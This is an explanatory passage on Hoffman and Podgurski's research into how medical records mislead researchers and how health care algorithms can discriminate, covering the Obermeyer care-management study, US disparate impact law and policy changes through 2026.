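Recent policy has moved further from what Hoffman and Podgurski proposed. In December 2025 HHS proposed removing more than half of the certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. CEPR (2025) noted that the debate over AI in health care resembles the one over EHRs thirty years earlier, when people also hoped for lower costs and better care.

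### When a million records give the wrong answer

*Finding a Cure* had proposed a national databank of patient records, with identities removed, for research. The couple had also described how researchers could use such data to compare treatments, and the legal review site Jotwell praised that work. But in *The Use and Misuse of Biomedical Data*, Hoffman and Podgurski (2013) explained how records that doctors keep for treatment and billing can mislead researchers. They wrote for lawyers and policymakers as well as scientists, because either side in a lawsuit may rely on a database study.

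*Measurement error* is a difference between the recorded data and the truth. Suppose researchers want to know whether a painkiller causes stomach bleeding, and they have records for a million people who took it and a million who did not. The drug makes no difference, and 1% of each group actually had a bleed. But doctors who prescribe the drug have heard that it might be dangerous, so they look harder for bleeding. They record 90% of the bleeds among users, while other doctors record only 45% of those among non-users. The database shows bleeding in 0.9% of users and 0.45% of non-users, so the drug appears to double the risk.

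More data makes this worse. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37 percentage points, so careful researchers would say the 0.45-point difference might be due to chance. With a million in each group, the standard error is about 0.01 points, so the researchers can rule out chance and may wrongly conclude that the drug is to blame.

*Selection bias* is error that arises when the people in a data set do not represent the people to whom the results are applied. Suppose that doctors now record every bleed correctly, but the database includes only people admitted to hospital. Everyone with a bleed is admitted. People who take the painkiller tend to have other illnesses, so 20% of those without a bleed are admitted for something else, compared with 5% of non-users:

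| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the population | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Admitted with a bleed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Admitted for another reason | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Share of admitted patients with a bleed | 4.8% | 16.8% |

The same harmless drug now appears to prevent bleeding, even though every entry in the database is correct. The error comes entirely from people missing from the database.

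Confounding, which made the insurance line in the parcel program look faulty, can also mislead medical researchers. If doctors prescribe the painkiller mostly to older patients, who bleed more often anyway, the drug will look dangerous. Researchers can adjust for age if the database records it, much as Podgurski and colleagues adjusted for the code that controls a statement.

Hoffman and Podgurski were also concerned that someone with a political or commercial agenda could deliberately misuse a large database by searching it until they found a convenient result. Among 1,000 comparisons with no real effect, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, and the searcher can publish one without mentioning the rest.

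The article recommended technical, methodological and educational remedies, and discussed data quality assessment and causal inference. In the painkiller example, researchers could check a sample of patients for bleeds that doctors had missed. They could correct for selection with the same kind of weighting that testers use after stratified sampling. Among patients admitted for other reasons, each user would count as 5 people and each non-user as 20, which would restore the true rate of 1% in both groups. But to choose those weights, researchers would need to know how often people without a bleed are admitted, which they cannot learn from a database of hospital patients.

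## What do Podgurski and Hoffman argue about discrimination by medical AI?

A machine-learning system finds patterns in *training data*, such as the records of past patients, and uses them to make predictions about new patients, so medical records that mislead researchers can also make its predictions wrong. Hoffman and Podgurski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care*, argued that these predictions can cause *algorithmic discrimination*, in which the use of an algorithm leads to worse treatment of a legally protected group. They thought US law gave most affected patients no way to challenge this discrimination in court.

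They were not against medical AI, which they hoped would improve diagnosis and might even reduce the effect of doctors' own prejudices. But they wanted it to be fair in three ways:

- **Equal outcomes:** minority and majority patients benefit equally.
- **Equal performance:** the system is equally accurate for both.
- **Equal allocation:** the system allocates resources proportionately to all groups.

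By "minority" they meant anyone the civil rights laws aim to protect, including women, older people and people with disabilities.

### Learning from unequal care

Measurement error and selection bias can lead to discrimination if they affect one group more than another. Hoffman and Podgurski added *feedback loop bias*, in which the training data reflect past discrimination and the algorithm perpetuates it. They cited a study in which women with heart disease were less likely than men to get cholesterol-lowering drugs and hospital procedures. Medical records show what treatment these women received, but usually not that it was inadequate, so an algorithm trained on the records will probably recommend less treatment for women.

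Suppose 100 men and 100 women need the same procedure, and doctors perform it on 80 of the men and 50 of the women. An algorithm that learns to imitate the doctors will recommend it for about 80% of such men and 50% of such women. If doctors follow the recommendations, next year's records will contain the same gap, and the algorithm will look accurate when someone checks it against those records.

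Strictly speaking, a loop exists only if the algorithm's output affects later data. An algorithm trained once on old records can repeat old discrimination without adding to it. Hoffman and Podgurski used the term for both.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Their best-known example is an algorithm that chooses patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

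The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. It wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. This seems reasonable because sick people's care usually costs more. The algorithm also left out race.

However, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that poverty can make it hard to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system may also contribute. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

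An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new algorithms to predict different things, then looked at the 3% of patients whom each one scored highest:

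| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions.

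Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Patients in the programme were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

A spokesperson for Optum, the company that sold the algorithm, took issue with the study, according to Massive Science. But Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the manufacturer had repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. (They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.)

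The case complicates Hoffman and Podgurski's idea of equal allocation. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the automatically selected group. If "proportionately" means in proportion to population, the biased algorithm gave them more than their share. Equal allocation makes sense here only if it means in proportion to need. Someone then has to decide how to measure need, and the algorithm measured it wrongly.

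### Missed appointments and kidney stones

Epic, a major vendor of electronic health records, offered a tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. If both patients came, they had to share the doctor's time. The tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. Another input was previous missed appointments, which are more common among people who have trouble arranging transport, childcare or time off work. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* noted that double-booking these patients could lead them to miss more appointments, which would be a feedback loop.

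Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics, but recognized that past absences would still reflect poverty. They therefore had clinics use the predictions for reminders and outreach instead of double-booking. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% in 12 clinics compared with a year earlier, though this comparison can't rule out other causes.

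Other algorithms use race explicitly. One score estimates whether an emergency patient with pain in the side has a kidney stone. It adds 3 of a possible 13 points if the patient is not Black. A Black patient with the same symptoms is therefore rated less likely to have a stone, and doctors may be slower to check for one.

### Why most patients cannot sue

The developers in these cases apparently did not mean to harm anyone, so the relevant legal theory is *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The workers won because these requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company could not prove that they were related to doing the job well.

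Hoffman and Podgurski explained why a patient would have more trouble than a worker:

1. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin by organizations that receive federal money. This includes most hospitals, because they take Medicare or Medicaid payments.
2. Regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, so a hospital could violate them by using a biased algorithm in good faith.
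3. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. They can sue only for intentional discrimination.
4. That left enforcement to the Office for Civil Rights at HHS. Hoffman and Podgurski found no case in which it had pursued disparate impact caused by AI.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010, looked like a way around this. It prohibits discrimination in health care and also covers sex, age and disability. But Congress applied the "enforcement mechanisms" of Title VI and three other civil rights laws instead of writing new enforcement rules, and courts disagreed about what that meant.

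In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a transgender man alleged that a hospital had given him inferior care. A federal district court decided that Congress had created a new kind of claim that wasn't subject to the older laws' limits. Another district court disagreed that year in a case about the price of hepatitis C drugs, reasoning that a law that uses Title VI's enforcement mechanisms is also subject to its bar on private disparate impact suits. Several courts later took the same approach to sex discrimination, while appeals courts disagreed with one another about disability. In June 2020 the Trump administration adopted the narrower reading in a regulation, and Hoffman and Podgurski concluded that almost no plaintiff could succeed.

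A patient can still sue for intentional discrimination, which includes *deliberate indifference*, where a hospital knew its algorithm was discriminating and could have acted, but did not. This rule gives hospitals a bad incentive not to check their algorithms' results by race, because they may learn something that makes them liable, and if they never check, they can say they did not know. A disparate impact claim would not depend on what the hospital knew.

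### Three changes to the law

Hoffman and Podgurski proposed that Congress let patients bring disparate impact claims, either by amending Title VI or by amending only Section 1557, which would limit the change to health care. They also wanted an algorithmic accountability act that covered all health care providers, and they wanted the FDA to include fairness in its standards for the algorithms it regulates.

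A right to sue would not make every unequal result unlawful. A hospital could defend an algorithm as a *business necessity* by showing, for example, that it consistently improved diagnosis or the choice of treatment. In the care-management case, the hospital could say that the programme was partly meant to save money and that the algorithm predicted costs well. But in employment law, a plaintiff can defeat this defence by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. An algorithm that predicted illness instead of costs would have captured almost as much of the avoidable cost (18.2% compared with 18.7%), so the patients would have had a good argument that such an alternative existed.

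Patients would have an even harder time discovering the discrimination. Doctors generally have no duty to tell patients that they used AI, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed records from nearly 50,000 people to detect the bias. The 2008 bill that Hoffman and Podgurski used as a model also offered no damages in disparate impact cases. Patients who won would get a court order and their legal costs, a remedy that would help future patients more than those who sued.

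Mandatory assessments could uncover problems that individual patients cannot. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2019, would have required companies to check important automated decision systems for bias and other problems, and to fix what they found. But it mainly covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on at least a million people, and so would have missed many health care providers. Critics also objected that:

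- the bill relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose enforcement was often weak
- companies had to consult outside experts only "if reasonably possible"
- the public had no right to see the results

Other critics thought the bill went too far or defined its terms too vaguely. Hoffman and Podgurski wanted HHS to have authority over all providers' use of algorithms. Extending the duty to all providers makes the burden more of a concern, because a small clinic that buys an algorithm has neither the data nor the staff to audit it. It would make more sense for the developer to do most of the auditing.

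FDA standards would not have helped with two of the article's main examples, the no-show tool and the care-management algorithm. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes ordinary patient-record software and administrative software from FDA device regulation. Administrative software includes programs that schedule appointments or predict future use of care from insurance claims, so both examples appear to be excluded.

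### When kinds of fairness conflict

Hoffman and Podgurski acknowledged that developers probably cannot achieve every kind of fairness at once. They gave the example of a lender that requires an income of $75,000 where White applicants tend to earn more than Black applicants. If the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone, it will approve a smaller share of Black applicants. To equalize the approval rates, it has to approve some Black applicants whose incomes would be too low for a White applicant. They advised developers to set priorities, but did not say which kind of fairness should usually come first.

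Removing race from medical algorithms also involves trade-offs. A common formula gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than White patients with the same test results, and this delayed their referral for transplants, according to *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*. Without the adjustment for race, more Black adults get a diagnosis of kidney disease and may get care sooner. But some Black people may no longer qualify as kidney donors, and doctors may change the drugs they prescribe to others.

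Hoffman and Podgurski accepted that differences between populations can be medically useful, but they objected that race is a crude way to capture them. Many patients have mixed ancestry, and an apparent racial difference may come from poverty, stress or a gene that only some members of the group carry. They recommended asking whether strong evidence supports an adjustment for race, whether a plausible cause justifies it, and whether it would reduce or increase health inequities.

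US medicine has largely decided against adjusting estimates of kidney function for race. A national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021, and in 2023 the transplant network began crediting Black patients for waiting time they had lost. Several other specialties are re-examining their race adjustments, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026).

### Fairness as a software requirement

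In the technical part of the article, Podgurski and Hoffman treat fairness the way software engineers treat reliability or safety. They argue that developers should specify what they mean by fairness, test for it and keep checking for it after release.

The first step is to write the requirements with help from patients in the affected groups, doctors, data scientists and experts on discrimination. This step matters most in the care-management case, where the developers' mistake was to require the algorithm to predict costs. Because the algorithm met that requirement, testing against it would not have revealed the mistake.

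The training data should represent the patients on whom doctors will use the algorithm, with stratified sampling if some groups are rare. The groups that matter are not always obvious. A Toronto company built a tool to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, but it worked only for native English speakers of a particular Canadian dialect. It wrongly treated other people's pauses and mispronunciations as signs of the disease. A developer who had checked only race and sex could easily have missed this problem.

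Developers should then test the algorithm on new patients and report the results for each group separately. Suppose a tool detects a disease in 810 of the 900 majority patients who have it (90%), but only 50 of the 100 minority patients who do (50%). The gap is not visible in the overall detection rate, which is 86%. Small groups are harder to test. With 100 minority patients, the standard error of the 50% figure is 5 percentage points, but with 10 it would be 16, and the developer could not be confident that the gap was real.

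After release, developers and users should monitor the algorithm, for instance by reviewing random samples of its use. They should also repeat the full evaluation whenever the algorithm changes. Even an unchanged algorithm can become unfair if a hospital starts serving different patients. If no one can fix an unfair algorithm, the hospital should stop using it or limit it to uses that do not harm protected groups.

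Some of these steps are getting easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify cost as a biased measure of need. But hospitals do not necessarily look for such bias. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), an interview study, found limited engagement with equity as these institutions set up their oversight of AI. This supports Hoffman and Podgurski's view that some of the steps should be mandatory.

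### What has changed since 2020

Michele Samorani, who studies appointment scheduling, told Healthcare Brew (2023) that the use of protected characteristics in health care was still "quite unregulated". In 2024, HHS under President Biden issued a new rule under Section 1557 that prohibits health care providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule gave providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

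This plainly covers the kidney-stone score. But a hospital that searched for tools that use race would not have found the care-management algorithm, which left race out. HHS also said the rule generally does not apply to patient scheduling. The rule could not give patients a new right to sue, because only Congress can do that. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021 to decide whether disability plaintiffs could bring disparate impact claims under Section 1557, but the parties dropped the case.

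In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed such rules from its Title VI regulations. HHS has its own Title VI regulations, but the order applies to HHS too. Hoffman and Podgurski had warned that government enforcement depends on political priorities. Because of *Sandoval*, patients cannot sue to enforce these rules themselves when the government stops doing so.

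The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed any of them. The new versions would address one of the earlier objections by requiring the FTC to publish summary reports. In January 2025, the FDA came closer to what Hoffman and Podgurski wanted by publishing draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices report performance for different groups of patients. But a year later it relaxed its approach to decision-support software, so fewer products may face that kind of review.

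Hoffman and Podgurski were still recommending the same three legal changes in January 2023, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman and Computer Science's Andy Podgurski discuss AI in healthcare* (2023). Podgurski does not appear to have published an article on wider risks from AI, such as loss of human control.
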